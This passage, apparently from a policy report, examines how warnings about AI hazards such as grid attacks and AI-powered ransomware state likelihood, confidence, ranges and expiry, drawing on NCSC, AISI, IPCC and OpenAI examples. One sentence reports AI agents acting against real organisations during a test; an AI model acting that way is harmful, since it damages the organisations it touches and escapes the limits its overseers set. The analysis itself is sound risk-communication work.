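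The argument about track records is partly mathematical. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the other. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, the better forecaster would need about a trillion.

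These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and somewhat more than 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event that rare, somewhat more than a thousand would be enough. Even fewer would reveal gross exaggeration. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will.

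So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of rare events undetectable. Their other objection still holds, because the 300 events would have to be things like coups and bankruptcies, and a forecaster who did well on those might still be unable to estimate the risk of extinction by AI.

Publishing a number can also distort later ones. Nobody can wait until 2100 to score a forecast, so FRI's tournament rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians give future participants an obvious figure to start from. Estimates could then converge without new evidence, and an official might mistake the agreement for growing knowledge.

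### Forecasts of cyberattacks

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for forecasts of milestones, such as AI's performance on a test or its effects on the economy. Forecasters can build a track record on such events, and the policies at stake are usually milder. The exception largely covers the NCSC's forecast of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack by 2028, since ransomware is common and the forecast has a deadline.

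The NCSC's forecast is ambiguous enough that it could come true without officials learning much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor find ambiguity in many milestone forecasts too. For example, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 96% but think the definition is so weak that the forecast means little for policy.

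It is less clear whether the argument applies to a two-year forecast of an AI system attacking a power grid on its own. Laplace's rule gives a probability between 2.7% and 33%, depending on when the count starts, and models of the steps in such an attack do not show how often a system would attempt one. On the other hand, AI agents have already acted against real organisations during a test, and forecasters would learn within two years whether they were right. The argument is a strong reason not to publish a precise figure, but a rough one may still be useful.

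Whether to publish a number depends largely on what it will be used for. A rough estimate is enough to justify separating a utility's office network from its control network, because the separation restricts nobody's freedom and also protects the utility against ordinary criminals. The same estimate would be a poor basis for banning the release of a whole class of AI models.

### Risk and uncertainty

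Doubts about such figures are much older than AI. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for measurable uncertainty and kept "uncertainty" for the kind that can't be measured. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurial Profit*, an article on the history of Knight's idea, explains that his "risk" covers events with a known or knowable probability distribution. The distinction doesn't depend on how bad the harm would be. A car insurer faces risk in Knight's sense because it knows roughly how many of its customers will crash, though not which ones, and can treat the claims as a regular cost. A government worried about extinction by AI faces uncertainty. Also in 1921, John Maynard Keynes denied that every probability can be given a number, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

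Officials still have to decide what to do. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that success is likely enough to justify the cost. Suppose a backup control system costs £10 million and would prevent a £2 billion loss if an AI system attacked the grid in the next two years. On money alone, it is worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 0.5%. An official who doesn't buy it is acting as though the probability were lower, even if they say nobody can know it.

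This reply has limits. The official's choice shows only whether they are acting as if the probability is above or below 0.5%, and it may not show even that if the budget had run out. The official's need for odds also doesn't make a forecaster's odds any good. But thinking about thresholds makes the forecaster's job easier, because an expert who could never defend 3% over 5% might still have good reasons to think the probability is above 0.5%.

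### Ranges instead of single figures

Imprecise probability is a compromise between publishing a single figure and publishing none. An issuer gives a range of probabilities when the evidence does not support one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* sets out the formal version, in which a person's belief is a set of probability functions and the person updates every function in the set when new evidence arrives.

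Alexander defends single figures by comparing three cases in which he would give 50% for heads: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and a mystery process whose outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. He thinks the figure expresses the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. This works in conversation, but readers of an advisory usually can't ask. A range would show them the difference, since it would be exactly 50% for the fair coin and close to 0–100% for the mystery process. Vallinder gives a similar reason for using ranges in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, which is that people's evidence is often too thin to warrant a precise figure.

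Whether a range helps an official depends on the decision. For the grid attack, an issuer could publish the range of 2.7% to 33% given by Laplace's rule. With £2 billion at stake, the expected loss is between £55 million and £667 million. The £10 million backup system is worth buying at either end of the range. A £200 million system is worth buying only if the probability is above 10%, and the range includes probabilities above and below that, so an official couldn't decide from the range alone.

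Even this range is too narrow, because it reflects only the choice of start date, and a record with no attacks can't rule out that the attack is impossible. If the issuer lowers the bottom of the range to zero, the range no longer determines whether to make even the £10 million purchase. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty, but reaches largely negative conclusions about using them and calls decisions under such severe uncertainty "inevitably difficult". Officials can adopt a rule for choosing when a range is indecisive, but their decision then depends in large part on the rule instead of the probability.

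A very wide range may also fail to narrow as evidence comes in, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. The starting beliefs behind Laplace's rule carry as much weight as two years of data, one with an attack and one without. If an analyst admits all starting beliefs with that much weight, however they divide it between attack and no attack, the probability of an attack in the next year ranges from 0 to 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* quiet years. The range is 0 to 40% after three quiet years and 0 to 2.8% after 70. If an attack happened in the fourth year, after three quiet ones, the range would move to between 17% and 50%.

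The analyst might go further and allow starting beliefs that carry as much weight as any number of years of data, since nothing rules them out. However long the record, some of these beliefs would outweigh it, and the range would stay at 0 to 100%. To learn anything from the record, the analyst has to exclude some starting beliefs by judgement, which the range was supposed to make unnecessary.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised a further objection, about successive decisions. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the grid attack, one after the other. The first costs £10 if the attack happens and pays £15 if it doesn't. The second pays £15 if the attack happens and costs £10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a £5 profit. A person with a single probability will always accept at least one, because the first is a bad bet only above 60% and the second only below 40%. A person whose range runs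 from 10% to 80% could refuse each bet in turn and miss the profit. Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga did not prove his case. Officials can reduce the risk of such losses by considering related measures together.

### What vague words cost

Officials who distrust numbers usually use words instead. Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a given date. To imitate analysts who use only a few verbal expressions, they sorted the forecasts into a few categories and rounded each one to the middle of its category. They then compared Brier scores before and after rounding. The table shows the average increase in error.

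| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as with phrases like "we judge" | 31% | 562% |
| Three, as with low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven from the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error are so high partly because their errors were small to begin with. A few questions also pull up the averages, and the superforecasters' median increase with two categories was 142%. For forecasters as a whole, using seven categories lost little accuracy. The NCSC's "highly likely" comes from a scale with several categories, so it probably loses much less accuracy than AISI's vague "could".

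The loss from using words is probably larger in practice, because the researchers assumed that readers would take each expression to mean the middle of its category, whereas real readers interpret the same word differently. Readers can also misjudge numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for people who put it about a thousand times lower.

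A lack of mathematicians is not a good reason to avoid numbers. Education and numeracy had little effect on how precise people's forecasts could usefully be, but an hour of training in probability helped.

The results apply fairly well to forecasts like the NCSC's, though the volunteers forecast an average of 76 days before the question closed, far less than the NCSC's two years. They are a weaker guide to the small probabilities typical of hazards with no record. The lowest of the seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, so rounding turns both 0.1% and 10% into 7%. In that category, rounding increased the superforecasters' average error by 86%. For all forecasters together, it increased the average error by 3.4% but slightly improved accuracy on the median question. The superforecasters' small probabilities therefore contained information that many other people's lacked, and nobody knows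 which group a panel on AI-enabled epidemics resembles.

The Brier score also barely penalises the errors that matter most in disaster planning. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 7% adds less than 0.005 to the expected score, compared with an average score of 0.153 across the study. With £2 billion at stake, the same error turns an expected loss of £2 million into one of £140 million. The study therefore can't show whether FRI's 0.3% estimate for an epidemic is better than "very unlikely". But an issuer with good grounds for distinguishing 0.1% from 10% should publish a number, because a word that covers both would hide the difference.

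### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

An issuer may worry that a wide range will make it look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some also saw a range, and some saw the number with a statement that there was "some uncertainty" and it could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.52 for the number alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

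Across the four online experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the numbers, and the verbal warning reduced it more than three times as much. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the numbers. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range around the unemployment rate made no detectable difference to trust. None of the ways of expressing uncertainty increased trust.

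In one experiment, doubling the width of a range did not make people think the number was more uncertain, so readers may need help to see that a range is wide. In another experiment, van der Bles and colleagues told people that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. This did not measurably reduce trust, but giving the same range without the central figure did. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, which is close to the ratio for the grid attack's range of 2.7% to 33%. A best estimate might therefore make a range of probabilities more credible, even though the usual reason for giving a range is that the evidence doesn't support a best estimate.

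These texts described the present, but an advisory is about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) asked 2,309 people in Britain about Covid-19 deaths in either the past week or the coming one. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust for either week, but a verbal warning again lowered trust in the number.

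Other studies are less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which giving future Covid-19 deaths as a range lowered people's trust in scientists. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

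Nobody in these experiments read about a hazard that had never occurred. Unemployment figures come from large surveys, and the Covid-19 forecast looked one week ahead during an epidemic that researchers were tracking daily. People might react differently to a probability between 0.01% and 5% that AI will cause an epidemic. The experiments also did not compare numbers with expressions like "highly likely", because the verbal warnings accompanied a number.

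AISI's "highly uncertain" resembles the warnings that lowered trust the most. If AISI had a defensible range in mind when it wrote "could", the experiments suggest that publishing it would have done little harm to its reputation. If it had none, making one up would have been misleading, and the public might well have trusted the range anyway. Participants rated how trustworthy a number seemed but could not check whether it was right.

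## How an advisory should be labelled

Suppose an advisory gives a 10% chance that an AI system will attack the power grid in the next two years. The issuer should add a separate label telling officials how good the evidence for that estimate is, because "10%, low confidence" and "10%, high confidence" call for different next steps.

Suppose an attack would cost £2 billion and a £150 million backup system would prevent the whole loss. If an advisory puts the probability of an attack at 10%, the expected loss is £200 million, so the system is worth buying. If the issuer has high confidence in the 10%, more research would hardly change it, and an official deciding whether to buy the system should buy it now. Low confidence might mean that the issuer finds 1% and 19% equally credible and has averaged them. If a study then showed that 1% was right, the official could skip the system and accept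 an expected loss of £20 million. The official would still buy it if the study showed 19%. The average cost would be £85 million instead of £150 million, so the study is worth up to £65 million if it finishes well before any attack. An official who has to decide today would buy the system whether the issuer's confidence is high or low.

Confidence also affects how far events should move the estimate. If an attack happened and conditions stayed the same, the low-confidence estimate of 10% would rise to about 18% for the next two years, because the attack would be strong evidence for the higher figure. The high-confidence estimate of 10% would barely change.

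### Keeping the two labels apart

People easily mistake high confidence for high likelihood. IAWN had high confidence in its last estimate of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, which was 0.004%. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American intelligence analysts, forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The directive does not bind AISI, but AISI's sentence to the prime minister has "highly uncertain" and "could" a few words apart, so a reader might think either that AISI doubted its evidence or that it thought the event about as likely as not.

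British intelligence analysts use separate frameworks for likelihood and confidence. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* describes the Probability Yardstick, which assigns terms such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability, and Analytical Confidence Ratings. Under the government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should use the yardstick for likelihood and a separate method to show how good their information and analysis are. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office responsible for both frameworks.

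### Three scales of words

The table compares the British yardstick with the scales from Directive 203 and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

| British yardstick | US Directive 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
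| Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

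An issuer that uses a term such as "likely" or "unlikely" has to name the scale it comes from, because the scales differ. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". The British ranges have gaps, so strictly speaking there is no British term for a 7% chance or an even chance.

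The UK government used academic research to match the British terms to how an average reader would understand them. It also expects the yardstick to discourage analysts from writing that something "might" happen. Like AISI's "could", "might" implies a judgement without making clear what it is.

None of the scales can replace a number for very rare events. On the British scale, FRI's 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic is a "remote chance", but so are 4% and one in a million. The American scale starts at 1%. The lowest IPCC range is narrower, but it still covers both one in 200 and one in a million.

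The IPCC also limits when its authors may state a likelihood. Under its 2010 guidance note, authors first choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. They may add a likelihood only if they can quantify the uncertainty, for example by statistical analysis, modelling or formal elicitation of experts' views. If their confidence is high or very high, they may give the likelihood without stating the confidence level.

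In an IPCC report, "very likely" with no confidence level attached implies good evidence. An issuer that used the IPCC's terms for an AI hazard without following this rule would seem to know more than it does. The IPCC's guidance also lets authors present low-confidence findings on matters of major concern if they explain why they are doing so, and most AI hazards with no record would belong in that category.

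### What the NCSC means by "highly likely"

The NCSC's judgement about AI-powered malware by 2028 very probably uses the British yardstick, on which "highly likely" means about 80 to 90%. The agency wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) that its assessment team uses the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction". The same team produced *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028 and came out alongside the annual review that contains the judgement.

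Looking up the scale can change what a warning seems to mean. In the 2025 assessment, the NCSC called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely to 2027". Many readers would take that as permission to ignore the danger, but on the yardstick it means a chance of about one in four to one in three. Few boards would ignore a fire risk of that size. (The NCSC was judging whether anyone would develop such attacks, and the chance that someone would use one against a British power grid is smaller.)

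The NCSC also warned in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely". It used a likelihood term to express what seems to be low confidence, and applied it to the whole subject without saying which judgements a surprise would upset. The claim that criminals will make more use of AI would still hold after most surprises, but a single surprise might overturn the claim that skilled people will have to stay involved in advanced attacks.

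### How readers misread the words

A published scale helps only if people use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities the uncertainty terms stood for. The answers differed markedly from the official ranges, even among those who had the IPCC's table in front of them.

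*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, underestimating "very likely" events and overestimating "very unlikely" ones. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the official ranges and helped them distinguish better between the terms. An earlier American study by the same group found that people's politics and views on climate change affected how they read the words, but printing the numbers helped whatever their views were.

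Readers interpret a probability term more accurately when its numerical range appears beside it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the American intelligence community's scale of probability terms on 924 people. With no guide to the terms, 32% of interpretations matched the scale. This rose to 66% when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Neither a table that readers could open with a click nor a note that appeared when they pointed at the term made much difference. An issuer that explains its scale on another page or in an annex should therefore expect most readers to guess what the terms mean.

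Even when the sentence included the range, a third of the interpretations were wrong. The experiments also tested only whether people understood what the writer meant, not whether the writer's probabilities were accurate. But the tendency to read probabilities as closer to 50% is especially harmful for rare hazards. Reading a 1% chance as 20% exaggerates it twentyfold, while reading a 90% chance as 70% underestimates it by about a fifth.

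Probability terms also change when other people report them. In *NCSC Annual Review*, its summary of the November report, the technology trade body techUK wrote that AI-powered malware "will likely be used" in such an attack. On the yardstick, changing "highly likely" to "likely" lowers the probability from about 80–90% to about 55–75%. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, kept "highly likely" in the article, but the title has only "likely". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* opens with "strongly expected", which is not a term on any probability scale, and quotes the original words further down.

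The same thing happened in June, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke about attacks on old technology in critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in that technology by 2028. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, reported in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that they "will likely" do so. None of these writers seems to have meant to change the forecast. "Highly likely" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, and an editor who shortens one to the other would be less inclined to change 85% to 65%.

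### Labels that mark a product as provisional

Some issuers attach a warning to the product as a whole. The US National Weather Service labels a new forecast product "experimental" while testing it in public. It publishes a description, lets people use the product for a limited period and asks for comments. It then makes the product operational, changes it or drops it. The National Hurricane Center, which is part of the service, introduced an experimental map of possible storm surge flooding in 2014 and made it operational in 2016.

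"Experimental" in this sense describes the map. The flood it shows may be real, so people under an experimental warning still have reason to leave. The label means that the format may change and that the service is still finding out how well the product works. An AI advisory could use the same label for a new method of estimating probabilities, as long as it also gave the likelihood of the hazard.

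The route from experimental to operational is harder to copy. Hurricanes come every year, so forecasters can compare the map with the actual flooding and ask residents whether they understood the map. An issuer of warnings about an AI system attacking a power grid may never have an attack to compare them with. It could still learn whether utilities understood the warnings and could act on them. But if the trial has no fixed end, the issuer could keep using the "experimental" label to excuse the warnings' faults indefinitely.

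The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) attaches a different kind of caution to its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which assesses influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not yet among people. Experts rate each virus from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, such as how well it binds to human cells and how many people have already caught it from animals. The CDC then calculates two weighted averages, one for the virus's potential to start spreading between people and the other for the harm it would do if it spread.

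The weights depend on how the CDC ranks the criteria for each question. With ten criteria, the one in place *k* gets a weight of

(1/10) × (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/10),

which is 29% for the first and 1% for the last. Nothing in this calculation involves how often such viruses have caused pandemics. A virus that scores 6 is not twice as likely to start one as a virus that scores 3, and the score has no time horizon. The CDC accordingly cautions that the tool does not predict pandemics. The scores help officials decide which viruses to study first and which to develop vaccines against.

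The disclaimer is accurate, and it suits AI hazards well. A testing body could rank AI models by how urgently they need further scrutiny without claiming to know the probability of a disaster. But people may still treat the score as a probability. The CDC calls its measure "risk" and sorts the results into low, moderate and high, and a newspaper that reports a "moderate" pandemic risk is unlikely to print the disclaimer. A name such as "priority for study" would need less explanation.

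### "Precautionary" and "cannot rule out"

A third way to label a model is to assign it a risk level as a precaution, as OpenAI has done. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the "High" level in some field requires extra safeguards. In biology, High means that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In July 2025 OpenAI took what it called a precautionary approach and treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to reach High.

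This makes sense as a rule for turning on safeguards, because proof that a model can help a novice build a weapon might arrive only after a novice has built one. By acting early, a company mainly accepts some expense and inconvenience, rather than accepting the whole danger while it waits for proof. The classification shows outsiders what OpenAI has done and that it acted on incomplete evidence.

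The phrase "cannot rule out" tells readers very little about likelihood, because it is compatible with almost any probability. If an issuer rules out only events with a probability below 5%, the phrase covers anything from 5% to 100%. If the cut-off is 0.1%, it covers anything from 0.1% up, and an issuer that demands certainty can't rule out anything with a probability above zero. One issuer could therefore truthfully use the phrase for a probability of 0.2% and another for 95%.

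The phrase "cannot rule out" may also reflect how much testing the issuer has done. If a model fails at 20 independent attempts to break into a simulated network, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 14%, so the testers can't rule out a 10% rate. If it fails at 300, the upper bound is 1%. The model may be equally harmless in both cases. An issuer could fix most of this by giving the figures, for example by writing that after 20 failed attempts it cannot rule out a success rate of up to 14%. Readers would still have to remember that this figure is the model's success rate when it is told to attack a simulated network. The chance of a real attack also depends on who has the model and what they want.

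### A complete label

A complete label has nine fields. The right-hand column of the table shows the entries for the NCSC's judgement about ransomware, as the agency and the press worded it.

| Field | What the issuer should state | The NCSC's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Something an outsider could later say had or had not happened | AI-powered malware features in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure; no test of "AI-powered" |
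| Horizon | A first and last day | "By 2028" |
| Likelihood | A number or range, with any word beside it | "Highly likely"; no number beside it |
| Confidence | A rating, with the reason for it | Blank |
| Basis | Record, model or judgement, for each part of the claim | Blank |
| Dissent | The spread of views and the main reason for it | Blank |
| Issue date | The date of issue and of the latest evidence | 3 November 2026; no date for the evidence |
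| Expiry date | The day the advisory lapses unless the issuer renews it | Blank |
| What would change it | Named findings, and the direction in which each would move the likelihood | Blank |

Even the fields that the NCSC filled in are somewhat ambiguous. "By 2028" could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, wrote "between now and 2028" and later "before 2028", while the NCSC's headline gives two years, which runs to November 2028. If the probability of such an attack is 85% by the end of 2028 and the chance is the same every month, the probability by the beginning of that year is only about 64%, which is "likely" on the yardstick instead of "highly likely".

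A label can also combine the time horizon with the likelihood instead of giving it separately. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026) lists Britain's "severe" level as "an attack is highly likely" and "critical" as "an attack is highly likely in the near future". The two levels have the same likelihood and differ only in timing. Neither gives a definite period, although an attack is highly likely in almost any country over a long enough one.

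The basis field should give the basis for each part of a claim separately. Ransomware has a long record. The NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 as nationally significant, according to Constantin, and most successful attacks still used familiar methods. The AI part of the forecast is a judgement about how criminals will work in future. The NCSC lists classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources for the assessment as a whole, but the list doesn't show whether this judgement came mainly from intercepted messages between criminals or from published research. The agency could reveal which kind of evidence mattered most without exposing a source.

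The National Risk Register has the same problem, because the Cabinet Office scores malicious risks with the intelligence yardstick but puts them on the same scale as floods and accidents. A 4 for flooding may be based on decades of river measurements, while a 4 for a cyberattack may be based on a few analysts' view of what a hostile state intends. A letter after the score, such as R for record or J for judgement, would distinguish them.

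If nobody dissented, the issuer should say so, because a blank dissent field could also mean that nobody asked or that the issuer left the disagreement out. For a panel, the spread of estimates is often the most informative part of the label. In FRI's forecast of a human-caused outbreak, for example, the median was 0.3%, but the upper quartile was 200 times the lower one. Although FRI was doing research and had issued no warning, it could fill in most of this label for that forecast, including what would change it, because it had asked how a new laboratory trial would alter the estimates.

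The UK government's analytical standards already call for much of what is missing from the NCSC's judgement. Analysts should rate their confidence and, where appropriate, identify indicators that would alter their uncertainty. They should also explain how each key judgement compares with earlier ones, and the standards also cover significant differences between departments. The NCSC may well have recorded all this in a classified version. If so, publishing a one-word confidence rating would reveal little to an attacker, though a list of indicators might help criminals avoid detection.

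The NCSC could have helped in November by explaining what had changed. Horne's forecast in June was about attackers using AI against known flaws in old technology, while the one in the annual review was about malware and ransomware. The NCSC called both threats "highly likely" by 2028. A utility's security manager can't tell whether the agency had become more worried or had described one expectation in two ways.

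### Expiry and retirement

The NCSC updates its assessments by issuing new ones. It published *Impact of AI on cyber threat* in January 2024, the assessment to 2027 in May 2025 and the assessment to 2028 in November 2026. The assessments have no expiry dates, so readers can't tell how long each one is supposed to apply. The 2025 judgement that fully automated attacks were "unlikely to 2027" covered a period that had not ended when the new assessment appeared, and someone who finds the 2025 assessment through a search engine may take it as current.

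The last two assessments were 18 months apart. AISI's two estimates of how long it takes for the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete to double are eight months and five months. At those rates, task length grows almost fivefold or twelvefold in 18 months, compared with 1.7-fold or 2.3-fold in six months. Six months is therefore a more reasonable life for an advisory about what AI can do in cyberattacks, even if its forecast covers two years. A warning about how slowly hospitals replace old computers could safely last longer.

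The end of the horizon is when somebody can decide whether the forecast came true, while the expiry date is when the issuer has to review the evidence and renew, revise or withdraw the advisory. If the issuer does nothing, the advisory should lapse, with a notice on the original page. A lapse shouldn't count as an all-clear, since the issuer may have lacked the staff to review the advisory. IAWN avoided this confusion by making its all-clear a separate notice.

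An issuer might keep renewing a warning indefinitely because nobody wants to be the person who withdrew it. Each renewal should therefore list the earlier likelihoods and dates, and the evidence that has arrived since. If an issuer has renewed a warning four times at the same likelihood without new evidence, officials can reasonably ask what would lead the issuer to withdraw it.

An advisory should stay interim until one of three things happens. If the likelihood falls below a floor the issuer set in advance, the issuer withdraws the advisory. If the event happens, an alert replaces the advisory, and the event becomes the first entry in a record for investigators. If the issuer acquires a usable record or a tested model, and so no longer expects the next review to change the estimate much, the advisory can become a standing one with routine reviews. For a sudden catastrophe with no precedent,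 the issuer may never get such a record or model, and the advisory should then stay interim for as long as the issuer keeps renewing it.

A rise in likelihood alone does not justify dropping the interim label. An issuer could estimate a 90% chance of an attack from thin evidence and expect to revise that estimate within weeks. The notice IAWN planned to issue if asteroid 2024 YR4's impact probability reached 10% would have been more urgent than its first warning about the asteroid, but equally provisional.

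## How an advisory can be checked before the event has happened

When an advisory's horizon ends, a scorer can compare the forecast with what happened, usually by calculating a Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If "highly likely" is taken as 85%, the middle of its range, the NCSC's forecast of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 will score (0.85 − 1)², or 0.02, if the event occurs and 0.85², or 0.72, if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

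The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating worsens a forecaster's score on average. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. But a single score proves very little. If the true probability of the ransomware attack were only 60%, the forecast of 85% would still score 0.02 six times out of ten.

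Officials would learn more from many forecasts by the same issuer. If the NCSC called 20 unrelated events "highly likely", about 17 should happen, and the chance of 12 or fewer happening would be less than 1%. The agency could start with its 2025 assessment, which covered the period to 2027, though some of the judgements in it would be hard to score. The NCSC wrote that the spread of AI cyber tools would "highly likely" give more attackers access to them, and almost any increase would make that true. It also wrote that keeping pace with frontier AI would "almost certainly" be critical to cyber resilience for the next decade, which nobody can check until the mid-2030s.

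For a rare hazard, even a long wait teaches little. Suppose one analyst puts the annual chance of an AI system attacking a power grid at 1% and another puts it at 5%. A quiet year had a 99% chance according to the first and a 95% chance according to the second, so it favours the first by only 1.042 to 1. For the record to favour the first by 20 to 1,

(0.99/0.95)ⁿ = 20, so *n* = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 72.6,

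which means 73 quiet years. AI as a field is only 70 years old. A single attack would favour the second analyst by 5 to 1 and cancel about 39 of those years.

One quiet year across 73 countries' grids provides much less evidence about the risk than 73 separate quiet years, because the grids' risks aren't independent. Many grids use similar equipment, and an AI system able to attack one could probably attack others.

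### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that people heed may look wrong afterwards. If the NCSC's forecast persuades hospitals and power companies to replace their old systems, and no such attack happens by 2028, the forecast will score 0.72 even if it was a fair estimate when the agency made it. Astronomers did not have this problem with asteroid 2024 YR4, because nobody tried to deflect it.

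AISI's warning is even harder to test because it depends on the world staying on "the current course", which AI companies could change. If enough of them slowed down, later events could not show whether AISI had been right. On the day Burnham read the warning's main sentence to MPs, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV, though he may have had reasons other than AISI's letter.

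An issuer can reduce the problem by giving two forecasts, one if organisations take the advised measures and one if they don't. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends conditional forecasts for a related reason, which is that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance can't tell from the figure whether any decision would change that chance.

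For a single national event, the advice will either be followed or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. Warnings addressed to many organisations are easier to check, because some will follow the advice and others won't. The NCSC could forecast, say, that 10% of hospitals that keep their old systems will suffer a serious attack within two years, against 2% of those that replace them, and later score both figures. The comparison might overstate the benefit of the advice, since hospitals that follow it promptly are probably better run in other ways.

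The issuer could also forecast attempted attacks, which defenders can record, including those they stop. A drop in successful attacks would then not make the forecast look wrong, though better defences might still discourage some attempts. The issuer has to choose its measure beforehand, because otherwise it could explain away any miss by claiming that the warning had worked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

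When a forecast can't be scored in time, the same forecasters can also answer questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collected both kinds of forecast in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They made forecasts on their own, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their answers. FRI offered prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

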